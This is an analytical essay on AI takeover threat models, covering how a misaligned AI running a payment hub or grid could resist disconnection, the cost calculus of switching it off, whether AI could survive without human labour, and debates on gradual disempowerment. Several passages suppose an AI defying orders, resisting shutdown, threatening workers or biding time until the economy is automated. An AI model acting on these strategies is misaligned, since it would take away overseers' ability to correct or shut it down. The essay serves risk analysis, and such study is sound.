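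Exclusion from payment networks does a lot of damage even when it doesn't cut a bank off completely. Matvos and Neiman (2026), in *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network*, studied correspondent banks, which handle payments for banks in other countries. Among sanctioned banks that still reported any correspondents, the share with a correspondent for dollar payments fell from 87 to 28 percent, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. In heavily sanctioned countries, unsanctioned banks also lost connections, probably because correspondents worried about future sanctions or the cost of compliance. Payments often still got through by longer and more fragile routes, and many of the unsanctioned banks turned to the Chinese yuan.

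This kind of power requires a hub and a state with suitable institutions. Farrell and Newman point out that the international oil market has too many buyers and sellers to have a hub. American agencies collected huge amounts of information from the internet, but the United States largely refrained from cutting other countries off, because it lacked the legal tools and successive governments thought an open internet served American interests.

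### If an AI held the chokepoint

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which "an actor" can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. The actor could be a state, but it could also be a misaligned AI that ran a payment hub and that the hub's staff could not overrule.

Such an AI would have fewer restraints than a government. In 2012 the United States and the EU put pressure on SWIFT because they did not operate its computers themselves, and its managers complied. Neither could easily have acted alone. An AI in charge of the software could drop a bank's messages without legislation, allies or anyone's permission. It could also use the hub against the country where the hub is located, including a government that was trying to switch the AI off. If people planned a replacement over the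 same network, the AI might be able to read the plans.

In another respect the AI's position would be much weaker than that of the United States, whose power over SWIFT came from laws, markets and the threat of sanctions, which would all survive the loss of a machine. Engineers or police can walk into the buildings that house a payment hub's computers. The AI would keep its power only as long as people could not retake the hub, or could not bear what would happen while they did. It would also have trouble striking a bargain. Iran could negotiate over sanctions because it knew what the other side wanted and had some reason to expect it to keep a deal. People might not know what a misaligned AI wanted or have reason to expect it to keep a deal, in which case they would gain little by giving in.

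A country with a second payment network is less vulnerable to whoever controls the first, unless the same AI runs both. Moneyness, a blog, suggests that Canada could end its dependence on Visa and Mastercard by building a domestic credit card system on Interac, its debit network. The blog also warns that Canada's domestic payments depend heavily on SWIFT, so a country may need a substitute even for payments that never cross its borders.

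### Reinforcement between sectors

Grid operators need the communications network, and banks need both power and communications. These dependencies weaken the manual fallback in each sector. Crews who run a grid by hand have to talk to the control room, so a plan that works on an ordinary day may fail when the phones are down. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that a communications failure can slow the emergency response, and the delay then prolongs the failure. They cite a 2010 modelling study in which networks that depended on each other were more fragile together than separately, but caution that real infrastructure has protections such a model may leave out.

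An AI could gain leverage in sectors it didn't run. An AI that managed only a telephone network could not open a circuit breaker on the power grid. But if switching it off would also stop the readings that the grid's control software needs, the grid operator would have a reason to object. Banks that depend on the network would too. A telecoms regulator that wanted to switch the AI off would have to persuade these other sectors to accept losses.

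Something similar could happen in politics. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to sway both governments and public attitudes. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which is set around 2049, describes how government institutions that have lost capacity delegate more to AI and so lose still more, while elections and budgets carry on as before. Such loops need not run out of control, and a bad failure may frighten people into rebuilding their own capacity.

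Backups that don't depend on the other sectors can stop a failure in one sector from spreading to another, as they did for Spain's large-value payments in the 2025 blackout. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against simply counting backups, since several that look separate may fail together if they rely on the same network or supplier.

### What it would cost to disconnect

A simple calculation shows how much the fallback matters. All the figures in it are invented for illustration. Let V be the value of one day's electricity supply, m the share of the service that people can run by hand, and D the number of days they need to restore the rest. The cost of disconnecting the AI is then

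C = V(1 − m)D

Disconnection is a credible threat only if H, the harm of leaving the AI in place, is greater than C.

Suppose V is 100. At first, people can run 80 percent of the service by hand and restore the rest in 3 days, so C is 100 × 0.2 × 3 = 60. Some years later, they can run only 30 percent by hand and need 20 days to restore the rest, so C is 100 × 0.7 × 20 = 1,400. H must now be about 23 times larger before switching off the AI is worth it, even though the AI may be no more capable than before and the government still has the same legal powers.

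| Share run by hand | Cost if the rest takes 3 days | Cost if the rest takes 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 60 | 400 |
| 30 percent | 210 | 1,400 |

In this example, slow recovery matters more than the loss of manual capacity. The longer repair time makes disconnection nearly seven times as expensive, compared with three and a half times for the smaller manual share. A country that could afford to fix only one of these problems would do better to speed up repairs.

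The formula is crude. It counts every day without power as equally bad, but later days are usually worse as batteries and fuel run out. On the other hand, people with only part of the supply would send it to hospitals and water pumps first, so the missing 20 percent would be worth less than a fifth of the total.

Harm also builds up. If the AI does 10 units of harm a day, the total reaches 60 after 6 days and 1,400 after 140. A government that expected the harm to continue for a year and total 3,650 units should disconnect the AI in either case. But ministers who would have to answer for a blackout this month might well put it off, and the manual fallback could decay further while they waited.

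Lawmakers have occasionally considered the harm that shutting down an AI system could cause. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez found only one other proposal that considered such harm.

### What the AI would lose

The calculation so far includes only people's losses. The AI might also lose its electricity, income and access to the outside world, and that risk gives people back some leverage.

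Suppose the AI would gain G by defying an order and lose L if people disconnected it. Let p be the AI's estimate of the probability that they would disconnect it if it defied the order. The AI does better to obey if pL is greater than G. If G is 50 and L is 1,000, it does better to obey whenever p is above 5 percent, so the threat can work even if the AI thinks people probably won't carry it out. But an AI with its own power stations and copies in other countries might lose only 60 if disconnected, and would then do better to obey only if p were above 83 percent.

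This leverage disappears if the AI is sure people will never accept the loss of 1,400, because p is then zero and the AI's own losses make no difference. A law requiring disconnection in certain circumstances would make the threat more believable. People could also disconnect the AI in stages, starting with a tenth of the system at a loss of about 140. Better still, they could leave the electricity on and withhold something the AI needs more than they do, such as new chips or a repair crew. The effect of this depends on how long the AI could manage without human labour.

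An AI's threats are also less believable when carrying them out would harm the AI itself. Farrell and Newman describe an argument by the political scientist Joseph Nye that states are less likely to launch cyberattacks when their economies are so entangled that they would hurt themselves too. Farrell and Newman are more sceptical, because dependence is often lopsided and a hub may lose little by excluding one member. An AI that blacked out a city would soon lose power itself if its data centres used the same power lines, but it would lose very little if they had a separate supply, which would make its threat more believable.

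## Could an AI keep the infrastructure running without people?

AI runs on electricity from power stations that people operate and on chips that people make. An AI that killed those people, or wrecked the economy they work in, would soon stop working. This is the strongest physical objection to an AI takeover. A superintelligence might plan, hack and persuade far better than any person, but it would still need people or machines to repair power transformers.

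### What would fail first

In 2022 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, objects that the AI would have killed itself as well, because the dead would include everyone who runs the power plants and who makes and installs their replacement parts.

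Electricity would fail first. Turbine governors and protective relays would keep working for a while with nobody in the control room. But nobody would deliver fuel, plan the next day's output or repair the lines after a storm, so the grid would probably go down within days or weeks.

The chips would last longer: AI Impacts puts the lifetime of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, at about five to seven years. Replacing one requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each step has only a few important companies, in different parts of the world, and their engineers pass on much of what they know through apprenticeship and experience. Other organisations have found this expertise hard to copy.

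Suppose every chip lasts exactly six years and the chips in use are evenly spread in age from zero to six years. If production stops, a sixth of the original stock wears out each year, so the share still working after t years is 1 − t/6. Half the chips have failed after three years and all of them after six.

Assuming an even spread of ages probably underestimates how many chips would still be working, because the industry has made more chips every year and most of the stock is young. If output had doubled every year until it stopped, the share still working after t years would be (1 − 2^−(6−t)) / (1 − 2^−6). About half the chips would then last five more years, but the last would still fail at six.

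| Years since production stopped | Share working if ages are evenly spread | Share working if output had doubled every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 percent | 98 percent |
| 3 | 50 percent | 89 percent |
| 5 | 17 percent | 51 percent |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

A careful AI could extend these figures by running its chips cool and keeping most of them switched off as spares. It might not need many chips. A few copies of the AI, running on solar-powered chips, could send robots to scavenge parts from abandoned data centres, and might have decades to learn how to make new chips. But the robots would have to be good enough for the work, and the AI's survival would depend on skills it had never tried.

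AI Impacts also accepts that a very capable AI might work out how to do everything in its supply chain, but argues that it would have to practise before it could be confident, just as people with good hands still have to learn a trade. Practising would mean making chips and maintaining an electric grid, which people would notice much more easily than an AI lying about its goals. An AI that didn't care about surviving could skip the practice. AI Impacts replies that the usual reason for expecting AI to seek power assumes that it has long-term goals, which it could hardly pursue after shutting down.

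One reader complained that the post never tries to solve these problems from the AI's side and so misses obvious ways to reduce them. The complaint is fair, and the solar panels are an example. Still, an AI that could keep the existing power stations and their staff would be reckless to rely on scavenging.

### RAND's conditions for extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, tests the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The researchers tried to disprove it by considering nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate.

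Vermeer describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A nuclear war would be a cataclysm, but some people would probably survive it. The team could not rule out extinction by disease, and thought that sufficiently powerful greenhouse gases could in principle make the planet uninhabitable. None of this could happen by accident. In every scenario, the AI would need four things:

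1. the objective of causing human extinction
2. control over the key physical systems that create the threat
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
4. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer's team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four abilities were missing. The AI needs the fourth because, to kill everyone, it would have to keep acting after society collapsed, for instance to reach communities that had isolated themselves. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) quotes the report's judgement that, once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI currently relies on "would almost certainly shut down". Vermeer allows that someone might build an AI with all four abilities, perhaps unintentionally.

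### How soon AI might manage alone

Self-sufficient AI is a system of AI, robots, factories and power plants that can maintain and expand itself without human labour. Cotra (2026) proposed it in *Self-sufficient AI* as something concrete to forecast, because people disagree about what counts as "artificial general intelligence". The test is whether AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Besides keeping the power on, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, put up buildings to house the chips, and build new power stations as they needed more electricity.

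An AI could have all the necessary skills and still fail this test. If people were still maintaining the power plants when they died, the AI might not be able to build and deploy enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra expects any such gap between skill and deployment to last no more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate their own work. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years, and that it is more likely than not within ten.

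Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, expects AI to need people for decades. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, he put the chance that AI could do without them within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median forecast was 50 years, and he saw a 10 or 20 percent chance that it would never happen. He has been too optimistic about robots before. Six years earlier, he watched wheeled robots deliver lunches at a university and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not that common, and Lee can't say exactly why.

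Lee and Cotra disagree about what holds humanoid robots back. Lee points to the body, especially the hand, because human hands have many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Robots can dance, but they struggle to pick something up without crushing it. Cotra suspects that the robots' brains are the bigger problem, as she thinks they were for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make useful workers out of bodies that factories can already produce. She isn't sure, and would like to know whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most jobs if people fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs.

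Upkeep is just as important to Lee's argument. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype that truly matches a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Meanwhile, a company can usually buy a simpler machine that does 90 percent of a task and pay someone to carry the parts over to it. Lee thinks automation will continue this way until machines do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and people do the rest. That economy would be extremely productive, but its AI still couldn't survive without people.

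An AI with good robots might also lack the necessary knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the chip factories running again. His reason is that thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

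Lee questioned whether automating a chip factory would be very profitable, since machines probably do most of the routine work already and people mostly fix the machines. Cotra replied that AI companies want many more chips than TSMC, the main manufacturer, can make, so anything that helps build and staff more factories is worth a lot. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that the real obstacle was transferring the Taiwanese experts' knowledge elsewhere.

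### How many people an AI would still need

The two also discussed a weaker milestone, more relevant to power grids, in which an AI might supply all the expertise and direct unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people altogether, though he hopes nobody would tolerate it.

Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on the labour of tens of millions of people. She can imagine millions of robots keeping a large AI population going with the help of only thousands of people. Lee is sure it would take more than thousands, because the jobs that need people are spread all over the world. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, someone has to be there when the machinery jams. Others have to climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables or crawl under buildings to connect them. Lee doesn't know whether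 the total would be millions or hundreds of millions.

Both figures are guesses. Cotra would like researchers to go through the whole AI supply chain, including chip factories and power production, record what people do and what machines do, and track how the number of essential workers falls. This number matters because a takeover would be much easier for an AI that needed a few hundred people than for one that needed ten million. The few hundred might be people it had threatened or who had joined it willingly.

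### Where robots stand in late 2026

Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoid robots are made and how capable they become, and Lee would pay particular attention to cost and repairs. Output is growing fast, though the exact number of robots is unknown. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports estimates for the first half of the year ranging from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese industry report that puts the Chinese figure higher still. The research firm Counterpoint, whose estimates are nearer the low end, counts more than 38,000 worldwide in the first nine months, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (Eastmoney, 2026).

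Most of these robots do nothing that would help keep a grid running. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) attributes over 60 percent of first-half shipments to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehouses 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots serving the public in parks, shops and similar places. At a conference in Beijing in August, a humanoid demonstrated how it could inspect power equipment, but replacing a transformer is much harder.

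Robots used in industry usually do only one task each. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) describes Digit, a robot that has moved more than 100,000 plastic crates in a warehouse in Georgia, and the Figure 02 robots, which loaded over 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina before their maker retired them after 11 months. At another company's sites, Digit moved about 25,000 crates with roughly 98 percent accuracy, which leaves around 500 for people to deal with. The consultancy Gartner predicts that fewer than 20 companies will have humanoids in full production in factories or supply chains by 2028. Agibot, the largest manufacturer, has placed groups of its robots on production lines for electronics and car parts, so robots may be starting to do some of the carrying and loading that Lee expects people to keep doing.

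Tesla's difficulties support both sides of the debate. The company has begun making its Optimus robot on a line designed for a million a year, but Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that outside customers will not get any until around the end of 2027. Elon Musk named the hand as the main hardware problem, because the fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects but survive constant wear, and robots cannot heal. He also wants to make sure that an Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use. These problems fit Lee's argument. But Musk said the robot's AI needs work too, as Cotra would expect, and Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks to improve it.

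A rough calculation shows how much depends on durability. Counterpoint expects shipments of about 50,000 humanoids this year. If output then doubled every year, factories would have made about 102 million by the end of 2036, around when Cotra expects self-sufficient AI. That total would reach the lower end of Lee's range. Doubling is plausible for the next few years, since it gives 800,000 robots in 2030 and the market research firm IDC forecasts more than 750,000. But if each robot lasted only a month in heavy use, only about 4 million of the 51 million made in 2036 would be working at any one time, and much of their work would be making their own replacements. Production figures alone therefore can't settle the dispute, and nobody has shown a humanoid that works for years in varied conditions with little repair.

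### Keeping the workers

An AI that cannot replace people might rely on them to keep the infrastructure running. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for important physical tasks. Repair crews go to work because the company pays them and because they want electricity at home. If an AI seized the company's control software and kept paying wages, many of them would probably carry on, at least for a while.

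AI Impacts doubts that an AI could get everyone it needed to cooperate. This would be harder than persuading or enslaving a hand-picked group, because the relevant experts work for many different organisations around the world and don't share a single outlook. The need for their cooperation is a serious obstacle as long as tens of millions of people are essential.

A large workforce would also have trouble organising against the AI. If line crews refused to repair the grid, it would slowly fail, and their own families would lose power along with everyone else. Disconnection poses the same problem, as discussed earlier. Engineers at chip factories are better placed to strike because they could stop work without causing blackouts. But by the earlier calculation, their strike would take three to five years to remove half the AI's chips, and in that time the AI could threaten them, hire others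 or learn the work itself.

An AI might also cooperate until people had automated the economy. AI Impacts argues that people would notice an AI practising the skills it needed, but this would largely stop being an obstacle. A chip company that paid for an AI to run its factory would see it practising and approve. The AI wouldn't have to build its own robots either. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots might be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, though proper use of existing security practices could reduce the risk.

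Waiting is risky for the AI because its developers might discover that it is misaligned, or replace it with a newer model with different goals. Waiting also gives people years in which they could improve their safeguards.

Another reply is that an AI could take control of infrastructure without meeting every condition for causing human extinction. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a response from Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, argues that an AI would be in no hurry once people had lost control, since they would probably never regain it. That is a strong claim about an AI that still needed human mechanics, but the response is right that loss of control could come before extinction. An AI could run a payment system against its owners' wishes without meeting the first or last of RAND's four conditions, which are wanting people dead and being able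 to survive without them. It would still need the other two, access to the controls and enough cooperative people.

### Which versions of the argument survive

The objection is strongest against a sudden takeover in which the AI kills everyone or brings down the economy. On the evidence of late 2026, an AI that did this now would almost certainly destroy itself. The main reply is that the AI could use a technology that needs neither robots nor chip factories. Cotra suggests that a superintelligence might design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and she doesn't think anyone can confidently call this very unlikely. Lee thinks such a technology could take decades to develop. Nobody has built one yet, so any scenario that relies on it needs a separate argument for it.

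An AI could still take over suddenly and leave people alive and at work, but doing so would require more care. It would have to take control without a long war or blackout, then keep fuel and spare parts supplied and wages paid. People would keep some leverage for as long as the AI needed them.

Gradual disempowerment involves no attack, so an AI would not risk destroying itself through one. Dependence on human labour would still slow the process down. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have influence partly because institutions need their labour, and if Lee is right, institutions will need a good deal of it for decades. That may not give people much influence if the work consists of fetching parts and following instructions through an earpiece.

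Christiano's mixed version had a violent ending and a quiet one. The violent ending now looks implausible until AI is self-sufficient, because the AI would have to survive the same collapse as everyone else. That objection doesn't apply to the quiet ending, in which automated institutions ignore a government's order, because the power stations keep running, crews keep repairing them, and the AI loses nothing it needs.

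## Would owners, voters and states let control slip away?

A quiet loss of control would not require robots or chip factories, but a great many people would have to let it happen. Critics of gradual disempowerment doubt they would. For example, an electricity company's shareholders want their dividends, its customers vote, and the government can send in inspectors.

### Owners who still collect the profits

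Suppose an electricity company replaces its whole staff with AI. The workers lose their wages, but that money goes to the shareholders, who are also people. Critics of Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same would happen across an entire economy. If AI did all the work and earned nothing, all income would go to the people who owned the machines, and they could have AI invest it for them.

The critics argue that AIs would accumulate little wealth even if they won the right to be paid. Anyone with enough computers can make another copy of an AI worker, so competition would push its wages down to the cost of running the copy. The AI would have nothing left to save after renting chips, and governments could tax any AI that did save.

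AIs' share of wealth depends on how fast their wealth grows compared with people's. Suppose, with invented figures, that people own 99 percent of all wealth and AIs own 1 percent. If AIs spend everything they earn, their share will never grow. If their wealth grows by 7 percent a year and people's by 5 percent, AIs catch up in about 240 years. If the rates are 15 percent and 5 percent, they catch up in about 50 years. The critics see no reason for such a gap, because people would have AI advisers too.

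On this view, each convincing version of gradual disempowerment is an example of one of two more familiar dangers. Either the AI is misaligned and doesn't really serve its owners, or it serves them so well that a few owners and officials end up with nearly all the power. The second outcome would be dreadful for everyone else, but humans would still control the AI. The critics don't rule out everyone losing power to obedient AI, but they think it is much less likely.

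David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered this objection in a January 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. He thinks ownership is more fragile than it looks. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet they missed out on most of the new wealth. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* draws a similar comparison, and one reader asked for statistics on what typically happened to aristocrats, which the comparison needs. Duvenaud's impression is that they ended up a little poorer while the country became much richer. If so, they lost relative power but were far from destitute.

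He also pointed out that ordinary people had no direct way to invest in AI companies such as Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic has since filed to go public, but under a structure that gives public shareholders almost no control, as Fortune reported in October 2026. Those shareholders would share in the profits but have little say over the AI.

Shares also have value only if courts and police enforce their owners' rights. If human labour were worthless, people who lost their savings could not go back to work as they can today. People with no capital would live on state benefits, and Duvenaud expects many of them to become more or less full-time activists, because pressing for a bigger payment would be their only way to get ahead. Governments would then have a reason to weaken these activists' influence.

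Guive Assadi is more hopeful. In *48* (2026), an AXRP podcast episode on property rights for AI, he treats property as a stable way for different parties to coordinate. If AIs owned things too, they would not want to wreck the system that protected their property, so people would keep what they had. This works only if robbing people would make AIs feel unsafe about their own property. It might not, since most of the world went on using dollars after Western governments sanctioned Russia's central bank in 2022.

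Duvenaud admitted he had no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small permanent income. His best guess was that the machine economy would keep growing until land or energy ran short, and a family living on an acre would start to look wasteful. Property taxes already push some older people out of houses that are bigger than they need. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that people would surely have reserved part of the Earth for themselves by then, since AIs would have the rest of the solar system. Duvenaud asked who would guarantee that. A single government might protect a forest for the monkeys in it, but if a city grows one house at a time, whoever lives next to the forest has a reason to take a bit more.

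### Heads of institutions who no longer rule them

Being in charge of an institution doesn't guarantee that it does what you want. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king can't spend the money it collects, as medieval kings could with the taxes collected by its forerunners. Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument expect government AI to likewise serve the institution rather than the person in charge of it. The AI in an energy ministry might draft regulations, answer objections to them and give the minister the final version to sign. If it served the minister personally, parliament and the courts would resist handing so much power to one politician.

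The critics ask why ministers wouldn't notice and have the AI changed, and why an AI loyal to the state would neglect the state's own purposes, such as protecting its citizens. For a power grid, at least, it may be better for the AI to serve the institution. An AI that refused a minister's illegal order to black out an opposition city would be doing its job. People would lose control only if parliament, the courts and the regulator couldn't change its instructions either.

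Duvenaud's example is the English monarchy. Kings once owned everything and had absolute power, yet they became figureheads. Critics reply that this process was violent. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed in 1649. James II tried again and was deposed. The American colonies won their independence by war, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. After all this, British monarchs gave up most of their remaining powers without a fight. If AI followed the same course, it would overthrow some governments by force and the others would then give in, which sounds much more like a sudden takeover.

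But power didn't depend only on force. Medieval kings had always needed their nobles, who tolerated the crown because it settled their disputes and who got rid of kings they couldn't stand. Persuasion also mattered. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who was much wittier than the aristocracy's defenders. AIs that wrote most of what people read might similarly persuade them to give up power. But wit, which was scarce in the eighteenth century, may be plentiful in future. Even if people who wanted to keep control paid for only 1 percent of AI-written material, their share could be about as entertaining as the rest.

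The two readings of the history are easier to reconcile if people can lose power before they find out. Charles I learned how little he could command when he gave orders and Parliament raised an army against him. People might lose control of an automated grid in the same way, delegating for years and finding out only when the system doesn't carry out an order. Duvenaud himself thinks the most likely course is gradual disempowerment followed by something faster, such as a coup. Today a general who announces on the radio that he is president still has to persuade the soldiers, and anyone who knows a soldier can phone and check. A robot army would obey whoever had administrator access. That is a strong reason to worry, but it supports the critics' view that a few people would end up with the power.

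### Whether leaders could agree to hold back

The critics also hope that the people at the top would see the danger and stop. It might take only a few dozen heads of government and AI companies. They would have excellent advice from their own AIs and would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

How much repeated dealings help depends on what happens to a country that keeps its word while its rival doesn't. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two rivals each gain 3 units a year by keeping people in charge of their power markets. If one hands its market over to AI, it gains 5 in the first year. The other then does the same, and both gain 1 a year after that. Over ten years, a country gains 30 if both keep the agreement, but only 14 if it breaks it. But if the first to delegate gets a lead that its rival can never close, it gains 5 every year, or 50 in total.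 So repeated dealings help only if neither country can win a lasting advantage by breaking the agreement.

Duvenaud compares the problem to the approach of a world war, when everyone can see what is coming and their efforts to prevent it add to the danger. Rival countries would also have to inspect each other's AI, including its training data and code, and neither may want to show these to an AI that the other built. Some leaders might accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for life and AI does as it likes afterwards. Duvenaud expects AI to make agreements easier to enforce eventually, but he isn't sure that people will still have enough influence by then to shape them.

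Citizens might not get the same AI advice as their leaders. Duvenaud suspects governments would keep fully loyal AI for themselves and allow the public only restricted versions, because no government wants its citizens to have an AI that is very good at organising protests.

### Strikes, protests and different laws

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, asks what everyone other than a few powerful people would be doing. He examines Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis and Kulveit and colleagues' paper, and complains that all the feedback in them makes things worse. In their accounts, one failure weakens the next system, and nobody gets angry enough to stop it. He blames this on technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society simply adjusts. He prefers a metaphor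 from a book on military history, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

According to Jedlička, several social mechanisms could change the course of events. One is that people act on their beliefs about a technology, whether or not those beliefs are true. Customers who wrongly think a bank is failing can ruin it by withdrawing their money. A rumour that an AI had altered a large bank's accounts might do the same even if every balance were correct, so in finance this mechanism could cause a crisis as easily as prevent one.

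Shared beliefs also help people organise. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage training data, and Hollywood writers have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks resistance could grow, partly because many workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, and radicals who have lost their jobs or independence to it.

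Early decisions can be hard to reverse, which economists call lock-in. In 1846 the British Parliament settled a commercial dispute over the width of railway tracks, and choices made now about AI could last as long as that decision. These choices differ between countries. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States and stronger social security to soften job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party can control both AI deployment and public debate. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would take the same form everywhere. People may also react in opposite ways. Some will grow attached to AI companions and defend them. Others will feel that AI is taking away their freedom and try to get it back, which psychologists call reactance.

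Jedlička calls the most dramatic possibility a social singularity. People might become so convinced that superintelligence is coming that their reaction redirects how companies build AI and how states govern it, perhaps so much that superintelligence never arrives. Ordinary protests and delays count only if they have that kind of effect. Jedlička points out that social change could therefore come before a technological singularity, the point when AI starts improving so fast that nobody can foresee the results. In the usual story, society changes afterwards.

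This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but a weaker reason to think they would keep control. The Luddites lost their revolt, and lock-in and attachment would mostly make AI harder to remove. Kulveit and colleagues do consider a revolt, and expect AI-equipped security forces to contain it. Jedlička himself allows that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades, or that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt.

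People would also have little reason to protest against a grid AI that keeps the power on and bills low, even while the last trained crews retire. Public anger doesn't automatically change the law, either. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded in 2014 that majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests.

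The differences between countries may be more useful, because a country that kept its manual fallback could help a neighbour that had not.

### Slow adoption as protection

People need time to resist, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think they will have decades. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Inventors have to turn a new method into products, and organisations then have to change how they work. Electric dynamos took nearly 40 years to make much difference to productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines.

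Safety concerns also slow the adoption of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models can fail in ways that are hard to spot. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. When automation outpaces the rules, regulators can update them. After the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, in which high-speed trading programs probably played a part, they introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control and to spend more of their working time supervising AI.

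AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes almost every part of this, beginning with the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Programming doesn't fit either side's view well. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. By September 2026, AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies, according to a note by Narayanan, so the change there took far less than 40 years. But the companies still needed people, and they released software only moderately faster. People in this industry therefore kept control even though they had little time to adapt.

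AI adoption in programming is a poor guide to adoption in power stations, because a company can test code and undo a bad change. Adoption in grids, networks and markets, discussed later, is a fairer test. The wider economy better fits the view that adoption will be slow. In their newsletter in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan cited the writer Derek Thompson's observation that American growth had been about average and unemployment was below 5 percent.

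In replying to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge an important limit to their argument, which is that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI. An AI that broke into a utility's control system wouldn't need the utility to buy it first, so slow adoption offers little protection against a sudden takeover. Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience, with defences spread across society instead of a single barrier around the technology, but admit that governments have been reluctant to pay for it.

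Narayanan (2026) also states an exception more plainly in *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he says their framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He explained why in the September note. People can keep control without checking every task, as long as the whole process still has enough points where someone has to understand and approve what happens. If AI research became a closed loop, those points could disappear. Narayanan thinks the closed loop would be a better target for regulation than superintelligence itself.

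This is a big exception. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a common view among people who work on AI safety, in which AI automates AI research within a few years, quickly becomes superintelligent and transforms the world soon afterwards. Narayanan thinks human bottlenecks will remain even when AI can do every task that anyone can specify. But if AI did automate AI research completely, he would no longer expect the past to be a reliable guide.

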